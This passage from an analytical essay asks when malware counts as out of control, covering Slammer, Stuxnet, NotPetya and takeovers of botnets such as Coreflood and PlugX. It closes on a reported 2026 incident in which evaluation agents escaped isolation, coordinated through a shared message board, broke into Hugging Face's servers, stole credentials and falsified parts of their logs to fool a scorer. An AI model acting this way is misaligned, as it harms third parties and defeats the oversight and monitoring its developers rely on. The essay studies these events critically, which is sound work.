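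Neither limit kept Stuxnet near its target, and by the autumn of 2010 it had reached roughly 100,000 computers. A cap of three infections per USB stick still allows exponential growth. If every infected computer passed the worm to three others, the tenth generation alone would contain about 59,000 computers. Stuxnet also spread across local networks, where the cap did not apply.

Researchers found Stuxnet two years before its stop date. By then, antivirus companies had long been able to detect the worm and Microsoft had patched the flaws it used, so local defences had probably already ended most of the spread. The stop date mattered mainly for copies that nobody had cleaned up.

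Stuxnet also contacted command servers that its operators could use to send it new code, but its most important targets were on networks cut off from the Internet. A limit in the code was the more dependable way to stop the worm on those machines.

### Slammer: saturation before response

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. The worm was 376 bytes long. With its addressing information, it fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which was enough to infect a machine. It only scanned for machines to infect, and had no date to check, no web address to contact and no way to receive orders. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found almost no clues to who wrote it. Nobody claimed it or found the machine where it started.

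Slammer's small size made it fast. Code Red spent most of its time waiting because it had to open a connection to each potential victim and wait for an answer. Slammer sent packets without waiting for replies, as quickly as the infected machine's Internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each copy of Slammer tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second, compared with 11 for Code Red.

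*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a separate report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000, the minimum number of victims, in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The actual outbreak reached its maximum scanning rate after roughly three minutes, then slowed because it was overloading the networks it travelled on. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the Internet.

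Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many were blocking port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used. Conditions for filtering were close to ideal because hardly any important traffic used that port and the worm's packets were easy to recognise. If Slammer had attacked through the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm.

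Even so, Moore and colleagues conclude that the filters did nothing to limit Slammer's spread, because the worm had already infected almost every susceptible machine before the first filter was in place. The spread ended because few machines were left to infect. Slammer had no payload, but its traffic overwhelmed networks, and people blamed it for cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. Outsiders reduced the harm by blocking the port, which relieved some of the congestion.

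There was little time to halt these worms. In the growth model used for Code Red, the infected share of vulnerable machines goes from 1% to 50% in about 6.6 doublings, so a complete halt spares nearly all of them at the start of that interval but only half at the end. Moore and colleagues give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, so the interval is about four hours. (The infection rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted implies a doubling time of 23 minutes and an interval of two and a half hours.) For Slammer, the interval is 56 seconds. Congestion must have lengthened it somewhat, but not enough for anyone to recognise the worm, understand it and act.

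A kill switch like WannaCry's would in principle have let an anonymous outsider stop Slammer, but the outbreak would have gone almost exactly as it did. At least six and a half hours passed between the first sign of WannaCry's domain and its registration. After the same delay, Slammer would have been at saturation for more than six hours. WannaCry's check also affected only copies that were just starting up, so registering a domain by then would have protected hardly anybody.

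Even faster worms are possible, at least in simulation. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 study by some of the same researchers, who modelled a version of Slammer that started with a complete list of vulnerable machines. It reached 95% of a million targets in 510 milliseconds. Nobody has released such a worm, and compiling the list would itself be a large task. But Princeton CITP concluded from Slammer alone, in *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, that only a widely used automated shutdown system could stop a worm of this kind.

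Slammer's constant scanning made it easy to find. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had stopped scanning after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Those machines could have been used later. A worm that stopped scanning would therefore have been more dangerous than Slammer, even though an observer could have mistaken the end of scanning for a sign of control.

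### NotPetya: a remedy for one machine

NotPetya's outbreak began on 27 June 2017, after attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread from each computer that installed the update to others on the company's network, using stolen passwords and the same exploit as WannaCry, and did not scan the Internet at random. Infected machines typically restarted within about an hour and came back with their disks scrambled.

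The "perfc" file protected only the computer it was on, so a single machine without it could keep attacking others on its network. A company with good management tools could have copied the file to thousands of machines at once, but security researchers published the remedy only after the outbreak had started, when many of the worst-hit networks had little left to protect.

NotPetya seems to have stopped spreading mainly because it ran out of machines it could infect inside each network, though administrators who unplugged network cables in time also helped. The worm didn't search the wider Internet, so a network with no infected machine and no connection to an infected partner was fairly safe. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week later, which closed that entry point to further attacks but came too late to affect the first one.

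### Whether an ending counts as control

The three views classify the outbreaks as follows.

| Worm | What ended the spread | Creator view | Anybody view | Relative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Local defence, informally coordinated | Lost; Morris tried to stop it and failed | Not lost; owners could repair or disconnect machines | Administrators regained control site by site; Morris had none |
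| Code Red, July 2001 | A limit in the code | Lost; the author could not change the date | Not lost; a patch and a restart cured a server | The author had set the timing but could not redirect the attack |
| Slammer | Exhaustion | Lost at release | Not lost, unless the halt has to come in time | Nobody controlled the spread; operators later controlled some of the traffic |
| NotPetya | Mostly exhaustion within networks | Lost, as far as anyone knows | Not lost; owners could disconnect or add the file | Owners who acted early controlled their own machines |
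| Stuxnet | Probably local defence, with a date for leftover copies | Partly kept, through command servers and limits set in advance | Not lost | The operators' control varied with each machine's connection |

On the creator view, the Morris worm is the clearest case of lost control. Its author wanted to stop it, knew how it worked and contacted somebody who could pass on the remedy, but he still failed. The objection that malicious authors can't lose control they never wanted doesn't apply here.

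Stuxnet is harder to classify. Its creators set an end date before release, which doesn't count as recall if recall means being able to stop copies on demand. It still seems reasonable to give them some credit for deciding when the spread would end, but how much should depend on how much damage the limit could prevent. An expiry date two years away is little evidence of control in the first month.

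The anybody view counts almost every worm as controllable, because an owner can always unplug a machine. Applying the "extremely costly" threshold from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not change this much. The Second Circuit puts the cost of dealing with the Morris worm at between $200 and just over $53,000 per site, far below that threshold. Yet Slammer infected nearly everything it could before anyone could respond, so calling it controllable throughout seems wrong.

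The obvious fix is to require that somebody be able to halt the software in time to prevent most of the infections or harm. By that standard, Slammer was beyond everyone's control during the few minutes that decided the outcome. The requirement also rules out saying that control returned when the worm ran out of victims. Other things being equal, a faster worm runs out of victims sooner, so if that counted as regaining control, the most successful worms would seem to be the ones people brought under control most quickly.

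A time limit does not settle whether Code Red was out of control. Owners had a patch more than three weeks before the July outbreak and another 12 days after it to prepare for the worm's return, yet it spread widely again on 1 August. On the repaired anybody view, the worm was under control the whole time, because people had both the means and enough time to stop it. Chin and colleagues would be less willing to call this control, because on their account a capacity that nobody is going to use does not count. Their answer fits the outbreak better, but it requires a judgement about what thousands of separate owners would have done. Before 1 August, the best evidence for that was the patching rate, which barely changed.

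## Outsiders who took over malware: skill, luck and legal authority

Nobody could have stopped Slammer or Code Red by remote command, because neither worm accepted commands. A lot of other malware does, and an outsider who captures its command server can instruct every copy that makes contact to quit or delete itself. Outsiders who have done this usually relied on a mistake by the malware's author, and they often had to wait for permission from a court or prosecutor. Their cases raise the questions of whether a halt that depends on somebody's mistake counts as control, and whether people control a program they are able but not allowed to stop.

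### Coreflood: permission to stop, but not to delete

Coreflood was a botnet that criminals used to steal banking details from Windows computers. It dated from about 2002, and the US Department of Justice put the number of infected computers at more than 2 million. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order that let the government respond to those computers in the criminals' place. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that the government won authority to seize 29 domain names and redirected the botnet's traffic to servers run by a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium. When an infected computer contacted the new servers for instructions, they sent a command that made the malware stop running.

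The criminals had built the quit command for their own use, but it also worked for the government because Coreflood did not check who sent it. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that many newer botnets required proof that a command came from their controllers. If Coreflood had required this, the government could still have cut the criminals off, but it could not have used the quit command.

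The command to quit stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, and the court had allowed the government to send it only to computers in the United States. Even so, contacts from infected American computers fell by nearly 90% between 13 and 22 April, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Contacts from abroad fell by more than 75% without the command. The government's main explanation was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus software caught up with it. Taking the servers away from the criminals probably did more lasting good than the command did.

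The command mainly gave owners time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped running, staff could investigate and repair the damage instead of rushing to stop data leaking.

Coreflood also had an uninstall command, which the government was reluctant to use. "They didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit," Barry Greene, the consortium's president, told Krebs on Security. The FBI planned to delete the malware only for owners it could identify who consented in writing. Owners could also opt out of the exit command if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still called the operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", presumably because it worried about the precedent of a government sending commands to private computers. The court issued a preliminary injunction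 that, according to the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, authorised the FBI and the US Marshals Service to continue stopping the malware from a substitute server.

### Retadup: four months from flaw to deletion

Retadup was a worm that spread through Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, by leaving disguised shortcuts on connected drives. Its creators used the infected machines to mine cryptocurrency. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes how the antivirus company began watching the worm closely in March 2019 and found a flaw in how copies communicated with their command server. The flaw let whoever ran the server make the copies delete themselves without running any new code on the victims' machines.

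Most of the infrastructure was in France, and Avast, as a private company, had no right to seize it. At the end of March, Avast took its findings to the French National Gendarmerie, which opened a case and presented the plan to a prosecutor, who approved it in July. The gendarmes then replaced the command server with one that triggered the flaw, and several thousand copies of the malware contacted it within the first second. By late August, the new server had removed more than 850,000 infections. The Hacker News (2019) reported that the police planned to keep it running for a few more months because some infected computers had not yet contacted it.

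While the prosecutor considered the plan, the worm kept mining and spreading, and Avast had to hide its work from the worm's authors. They could still send any program to hundreds of thousands of computers, and Avast feared that if they learned of the planned takedown, they would send ransomware to make a final profit. They could presumably also have repaired the flaw. The outsiders' ability to stop Retadup therefore depended on keeping their work secret for more than three months.

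Retadup's creators were not especially careful. They boasted about the worm on Twitter, where one called it "my baby", and accidentally infected the programs on their own command server with somebody else's malware. But they did direct Retadup until 8 July, when the FBI took down the American part of the infrastructure and they lost their remaining control of it. On the creator view, the loss of control therefore dates to 8 July, after police had started deleting the worm.

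### Emotet: an update from the police

Emotet's operators infected computers and sold access to them to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. FBI agents identified about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. Police and other agencies from eight countries took control of the servers in January 2021 after working on the case for over two years, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021).

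Police took over Emotet without needing a flaw like Retadup's. Its copies fetched updates from servers, some of them in a country whose police were part of the operation. Around 26 January, officers replaced the malware on the servers there with their own file, which made infected computers contact the police instead of the criminals and contained an uninstaller set to run in April. Hasherezade and Segura, of the security firm Malwarebytes, quote a US affidavit that attributes the replacement to "a trusted foreign law enforcement partner", which news reports identified as Germany's Federal Criminal Police.

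Malwarebytes suggested that the police waited three months so that administrators could check their systems for other infections, Duo reports. This makes sense, because deleting Emotet would not delete other malware that Emotet's customers had installed, and might remove the clue that would lead an administrator to that malware. By mid-April the police servers were receiving traffic from more than 50,000 systems. The uninstaller then removed the entries that made Emotet run when the computer started, but TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes Malwarebytes's finding that it tried and failed to move the program file. An inactive file apparently remained on cleaned machines.

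Some people were uneasy about police distributing software through a botnet, even to remove it. One analyst told Duo that taking control of a botnet from the inside had major legal implications, and thought this was why the US Department of Justice made clear that foreign officers had done it.

The operation stopped the existing copies but not all of the people behind them. In November 2021 Emotet began infecting computers again, using new servers.

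### PlugX: a worm for seven dollars

PlugX is a spying program that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used since about 2008. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda gave one version the ability to copy itself onto USB flash drives, apparently to reach networks not connected to the Internet. Each copy contacted a single IP address for commands. The worm kept spreading after its operators stopped using the server at that address. SecurityWeek reports that they probably stopped because the worm had spread too widely for them to manage.

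In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024), who worked for the French security firm Sekoia, describe looking for that server. On 21 September 2023 nothing answered at its address, so they acquired the address for $7. Within about an hour, their own server was receiving roughly 1,000 requests a second. Over the next six months, it received requests from 2.5 million Internet addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The worm did not assign identifying numbers to infected computers, so nobody knows how many there were.

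Anyone else could have bought the address for $7. PlugX did not check that orders came from its operators, so whoever held the address could make infected computers run any program. Aimé and Meslay point out that an outsider could still control the botnet even though it could be considered dead. They also mention that the same cheap method has worked on other malware.

They worked out two ways of removing the worm. The first used PlugX's own self-delete command, which the server could trigger by sending the same short reply to every computer. But this left any flash drive infected and able to bring the worm back. The second sent a small program that cleaned the computer and any flash drive plugged into it at the time, though other drives would have stayed infected. This method was much more intrusive, since the program had to move the owner's files back to where PlugX had found them and delete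 the files that PlugX had gathered for theft.

Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to tens of thousands of computers a day, but decided not to because of the legal risk. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that the firm left the choice to national police forces and cybersecurity agencies. Each country could list the networks it wanted cleaned, and Sekoia would give it three months' access to a system for cleaning them.

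The legal risk was real, at least in the United States. US law makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages somebody's computer without authorisation, and damage includes impairing the availability of a program. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* cites this law against the hackers. Read literally, the law could also apply to a stranger who deletes the hackers' program from a victim's computer. Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but a company with customers and staff has little reason to take the risk.

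The FBI could get around this problem because of a rule change that came after Coreflood. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules has let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. The officials who proposed the change expected investigators to use it for "remotely installing software on a large number of affected victim computers", a phrase the Department of Justice has quoted in another warrant application. For PlugX, the FBI tested the self-delete command, found that it did not touch legitimate files, and obtained the first of nine consecutive warrants on 28 August 2024. French police, who had gained access to the server by then, worked with the FBI to send the command to American computers as those computers contacted the server.

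By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American Internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over a year, so these figures don't show what share of the infected machines the FBI cleaned. But the agent who applied for the last warrant wrote in December that numerous American computers were still infected.

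Other countries' results were also modest compared with the size of the outbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked Sekoia for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the worm remotely, and ten did so under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office. Those ten sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address, perhaps because many computers shared an address and perhaps because infected flash drives kept reinfecting newly cleaned machines.

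The campaign mostly used the simple self-delete command, which does not clean flash drives. It also could not reach computers that never connect to the Internet, which the worm's makers had added the flash-drive feature to get into. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable", even though they controlled the server this version contacted and had a working command to delete it.

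### Welchia: a remedy without permission

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later somebody released a second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, which used the same flaw to enter computers and try to clean them without their owners' permission. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. It was also programmed to delete itself in 2004.

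Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, but it caused some owners more harm than Blaster had. Its search for new machines produced so much traffic that it clogged networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also disrupted check-in at Air Canada.

Welchia's author had no known way to call it back before its expiry date, which was months away. The worm searched for machines to infect, including ones that Blaster had never reached. A police server that sends a delete command answers only computers that already have the malware and have asked for orders, and the police can switch it off if something goes wrong. On the creator view, Welchia was also out of control, even though its author was trying to end the Blaster outbreak.

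The case also shows why legal permission matters. To get its warrants, the FBI had to specify which computers it would access and what it would delete, and it tested the command first. Welchia's author was accountable to nobody and gave hospitals and airlines no chance to refuse.

### Worms in package registries

Programmers build much of their software from ready-made packages that they download from public registries. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole login credentials from programmers' computers and used them to publish infected versions of packages those programmers maintained, so anyone who installed one could be infected too. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the worm.

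GitHub was in a much better position than Sekoia because it owned the registry that Shai-Hulud depended on and didn't need a warrant to delete files from its own servers. But cleaning the registry did not clean the programmers' computers or secure the stolen credentials, which their owners had to do themselves.

A second version, which appeared in November 2025, tried to destroy the files in the user's home directory if it could no longer steal credentials or send out what it had stolen. Researchers at GitLab, a rival of GitHub, warned that a sudden mass takedown could destroy files on many infected computers at once. This resembles the retaliation that Avast feared from Retadup's authors, except that this malware's authors would not have to notice the takedown and give an order.

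CanisterWorm, which spread through the npm registry in March 2026, looked up its instructions on a blockchain network. Many independent computers on the network hold the same data, so police had no single command server to seize. The registry could still remove infected packages.

The November worm is a hard case for people who judge control by whether anybody can stop a program. The platform owners could stop it from spreading, but perhaps not without other people losing their files. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, control is also lost when regaining it would be extremely costly, and a worm's author can deliberately increase the damage that stopping it would cause. The loss of a few thousand home directories falls far short of that threshold, but the same design might meet it in a program on hospital or power-grid computers.

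### Whether a mistake makes a halt lucky

Avast was lucky that Retadup's creators made a mistake in designing the worm, but finding and using that mistake took skill. Avast found the flaw by studying the worm, tested its plan on its own machines, and knew before July what the new server would do. Marcus Hutchins, by contrast, did not know what would happen when he registered WannaCry's domain. Outsiders who understand a mistake and have tested a way to use it can meet Chin and colleagues' requirement that a party be able to reach its goal reliably.

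Chance matters more when judging malware in advance than in hindsight. In 2018, nobody could have counted on Retadup having a flaw. Still, malware writers make this sort of mistake often enough for forecasters to take it into account. Coreflood was already old-fashioned in 2011 for accepting commands from anybody, yet the PlugX worm, which professional spies compiled in 2020, did the same. A forecaster could reasonably expect outsiders to find a weakness in much ordinary malware, but not in a program whose creator had studied these cases.

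An outsider can also lose control if the operator takes it back. Retadup's authors could have sent out a repaired version at any time before the takedown. The FBI feared that publicity might help the hackers change PlugX, so it asked the court for a delay in notifying owners. By then, Sekoia had already described the self-delete command at a public conference, and the hackers had lost the server they would have used to send a change. Sekoia therefore had a firmer hold on PlugX than Avast had on Retadup, through the operators' neglect as well as its own skill.

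The Emotet operation depended least on luck. The police needed years of investigation and the power to seize servers, but they did not need a flaw that let outsiders command the malware. If a halt counted as control only when it did not depend on a flaw in the malware, Emotet would probably be the only one of these four botnets to qualify.

### Able, allowed and willing

People who could stop these programs were not always allowed to, and some chose to do less than they could even when they had permission.

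| Case | Who was able to act | Permission | What they chose to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | US government, with the botnet's domains | Court order for US computers | Told copies to quit; planned to delete only with written consent |
| Retadup, 2019 | Avast and the gendarmes together | Prosecutor's approval after more than three months | Deleted every copy that made contact |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police who held the servers | Police powers in the countries involved | Cut off the operators at once, removed the malware three months later |
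| PlugX, 2023–2025 | Sekoia from September 2023 | None for Sekoia alone; later French authorities and US warrants | Waited, then deleted copies in the countries that took part |
| Welchia, 2003 | Its anonymous author | None | Acted anyway |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | GitHub, within its own registry | GitHub's ownership of npm | Removed packages and blocked uploads |

Most of this table is irrelevant to the creator view, because an outsider's permission to stop a program has no effect on what its creator can do. But the view does help explain how PlugX's operators lost control. They once had a working delete command and gave it up by abandoning the address. They, or anyone else, could have taken the address over until Sekoia did. Even while they held it, though, they could not have recalled the copies on flash drives and isolated networks, so they lost part of their control when the worm first reached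 a drive they could not trace.

The simplest version of the anybody view implies that PlugX was never out of control while the address was for sale, because anyone could have bought it for $7 and ordered most connected copies to delete themselves. That seems odd for a worm that was spreading around the world with nobody directing it. Requiring that somebody be legally allowed to stop the worm gives a more natural answer, that control returned in 2024 when the French and American operations began. But the worm would then be under control in ten countries and out of control in the rest, even though it had the same flaw and the same people watching it everywhere.

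People who care mainly about catastrophes have a good reason to leave permission out when judging whether software is out of control. A government facing a disaster can change a rule or issue an order within hours, but it cannot make a program accept a command it was built to reject. In less urgent cases, the delay is part of the harm. Retadup's victims waited more than three months while two organisations knew how to help them, and American owners of computers with PlugX waited about 11 months from the day Sekoia took the address.

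Chin and colleagues' account handles willingness better, because it does not count a capacity that a party will not use as control. In the spring of 2024, Sekoia controlled who could send commands to PlugX, since it held the address and meant to keep it. It did not control whether the worm stayed on people's computers, because it had decided not to delete anything without authority. National authorities could change that, but only for their own networks and only if they chose to. Of the 22 countries that showed interest in removing the worm, 12 did not proceed. Computers there stayed infected unless their owners cleaned them, although Sekoia had a command that would have removed the worm.

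## AI agents in 2026: who noticed and who stopped them

Sekoia knew that PlugX was still spreading and had a command to delete it, but lacked permission to use the command. In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its AI agents but didn't know it needed to. Some of them had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and needed nobody's permission to switch them off, but it took nine days to find out that they had attacked Hugging Face.

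The agents were language models that worked through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack software, and meant to keep them cut off from the Internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents nevertheless found a shared place to leave messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored.

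Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to the agents' messages and reasoning. But the agreed scope did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, they did not check the company's own report, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Almost everything known about who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The report is fairly frank, since it includes warnings that the company failed to act on.

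### Warnings before the attack

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the Internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. The agents were leaving one another messages on a server that supplied software packages, and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

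The activity continued until its volume crashed the server late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, and took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt server. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Agents reached the public Internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

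Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, the responders knew roughly what the agents were doing but did not think it serious enough to stop. OpenAI reports that even after the crash, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why the messages mattered, although an internal team and the on-call responders had both seen them. Some people in a company can therefore know about a problem while those who could order a shutdown do not.

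### What ended the intrusion

On Saturday 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 (all times UTC) and ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, because they saw no sign that the agents expected to run out of budget together, but they did not check the ends of the transcripts. If one of OpenAI's own systems ended the runs, the company interrupted much of the attack without knowing that an attack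 was under way.

Activity fell sharply after that, but the remaining agents still did serious damage. They collected more credentials that afternoon and copied Hugging Face's source code just before 01:00 on 13 July, nearly a day after the other agents' runs had ended.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an automated system that uses language models to sort through security data. Staff closed the flaw, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. They also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to lock the agents out of a customer's environment that the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, as quoted by the link blog skybrian, puts the last recovered agent action at 14:14, about 46 hours after the first command. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious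 one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that it might have reacted sooner if the attack had not begun on a Saturday.

The lockout protected only Hugging Face, much as disconnecting one computer from a network protects only that computer from a worm. Some agents kept running at OpenAI after losing access. According to Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning, one of them assumed the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered.

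### How OpenAI found out

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly named its own models as the source. Hugging Face had worked out that a system of autonomous AI agents was responsible, but not whose it was, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

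At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into them in a separate incident that the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including keys to security tools. At 17:34, the agents solved one of their assigned challenges. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

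The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first saw that name. If someone at Hugging Face had recognised it on 13 July, a phone call to OpenAI might have stopped the agents almost a week earlier. OpenAI learned of the attack only because its agents later set off an alarm by doing something else.

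Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July they shut down another version from the same family, which they had found only after that report.

### Why the agents were not a worm

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab, to ask why nobody has charged OpenAI with a computer crime. The comparison is also useful for thinking about control, because Morris knew within hours that his worm had gone wrong but could not stop it, while OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know they had attacked anyone.

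The agents also spread differently from a worm, and "spread" may be the wrong word. OpenAI describes no case in which a model copied itself to another machine. The swarm grew because OpenAI's researchers kept launching agents, tens of thousands of them from 7 July onward. Many from the batches launched on 10 and 11 July found the message board and joined in.

The agents installed a small control program on Hugging Face's workers, and the program checked for new orders every five seconds. The agents placed it on each worker themselves and it did not copy itself, so the arrangement was closer to a small botnet with AI agents in place of the human operator. Hugging Face calls the agents' command system "self-migrating", but the term refers to the channels that carried the orders, not to the models.

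Agents shared credentials, tools and unfinished work with other agents that OpenAI had launched later. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to take control of OpenAI's package server again. Ending every run on 13 July would therefore still have left material that the next batch of agents could use. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

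These differences limit what we can learn about worms from the incident. Because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, the company could in principle reach all of them at once, whereas worm authors can rarely reach every copy of their worm. If a model had copied itself to someone else's computer, ending the runs at OpenAI would not have stopped that copy.

### Able to stop it, but unaware of the need

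On the morning of the WannaCry outbreak, people knew that a worm was spreading but not that registering a domain would halt it. OpenAI, by contrast, knew how to halt its agents but didn't know they were attacking another company. In one respect OpenAI's ignorance was easier to fix, because a single message could have told it about the attack, whereas nobody could be sure in advance that WannaCry had a weakness. But OpenAI could also have remained unaware for much longer, because people don't look for a way to stop an attack they haven't noticed, whereas analysts were already looking for a way to stop WannaCry.

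It is odd to say that OpenAI was in control throughout, although doing so puts the blame in the right place, since the company had a working switch and several warnings. If a man looks at his phone while the dog on his leash bites a passer-by, few people would say the dog was under control, even though he could have pulled it back at any moment.

The ability to stop a system is even less useful if the system can affect whether anyone learns that it needs to be stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts, though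 the two reports may be describing different records. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they cannot rule out that it missed or misreported something.

It seems best to say that a creator is in control only if its own monitoring would lead it to stop the system before most of the harm occurs. OpenAI failed this test in the Hugging Face attack, which another company ended six days before OpenAI stopped any runs. Slammer spread too fast for its creator to stop it in time, but the agents took more than three days to get from the public Internet to Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI could have stopped them at any point if the right people had been watching.

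OpenAI has since deployed monitoring that examines the agents' reasoning and actions, and it says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that judgement after it knew what to look for, and an alert does not stop a run by itself. Staff received one on 27 June, understood much of it, and let the run continue.

OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. The company now expects teams responding to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

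This test makes control depend on how good somebody's alarms are, so many ordinary security failures would count as lost control. Some may object to this, but those failures would not all be equally serious. For example, a short loss of control over a harmless program would be minor.

### How the three views judge the incidents

OpenAI's agents took over systems they were not supposed to control on at least three occasions that summer.

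| Incident | First noticed by | Ended by | Creator view | Anybody view | Relative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI, on 27 June | OpenAI, after the server crashed | Not lost | Not lost | OpenAI noticed but misjudged what it saw |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, after many runs had stopped for unknown reasons | Not lost, because OpenAI could end the runs | Not lost | OpenAI lacked control of its agents; Hugging Face lost control of some servers and regained it |
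| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | OpenAI, the same day | OpenAI | Not lost | Not lost | OpenAI regained control in stages, starting that evening |

Under the creator view, the answer is the same each time because the only test is whether OpenAI could end the runs. Other definitions that name the creator can be stricter. SB 53, for example, refers to a model evading the control of its developer. That phrase would probably cover at least the Hugging Face attack, because the agents plainly got around limits that OpenAI had set, even though OpenAI could still end the runs.

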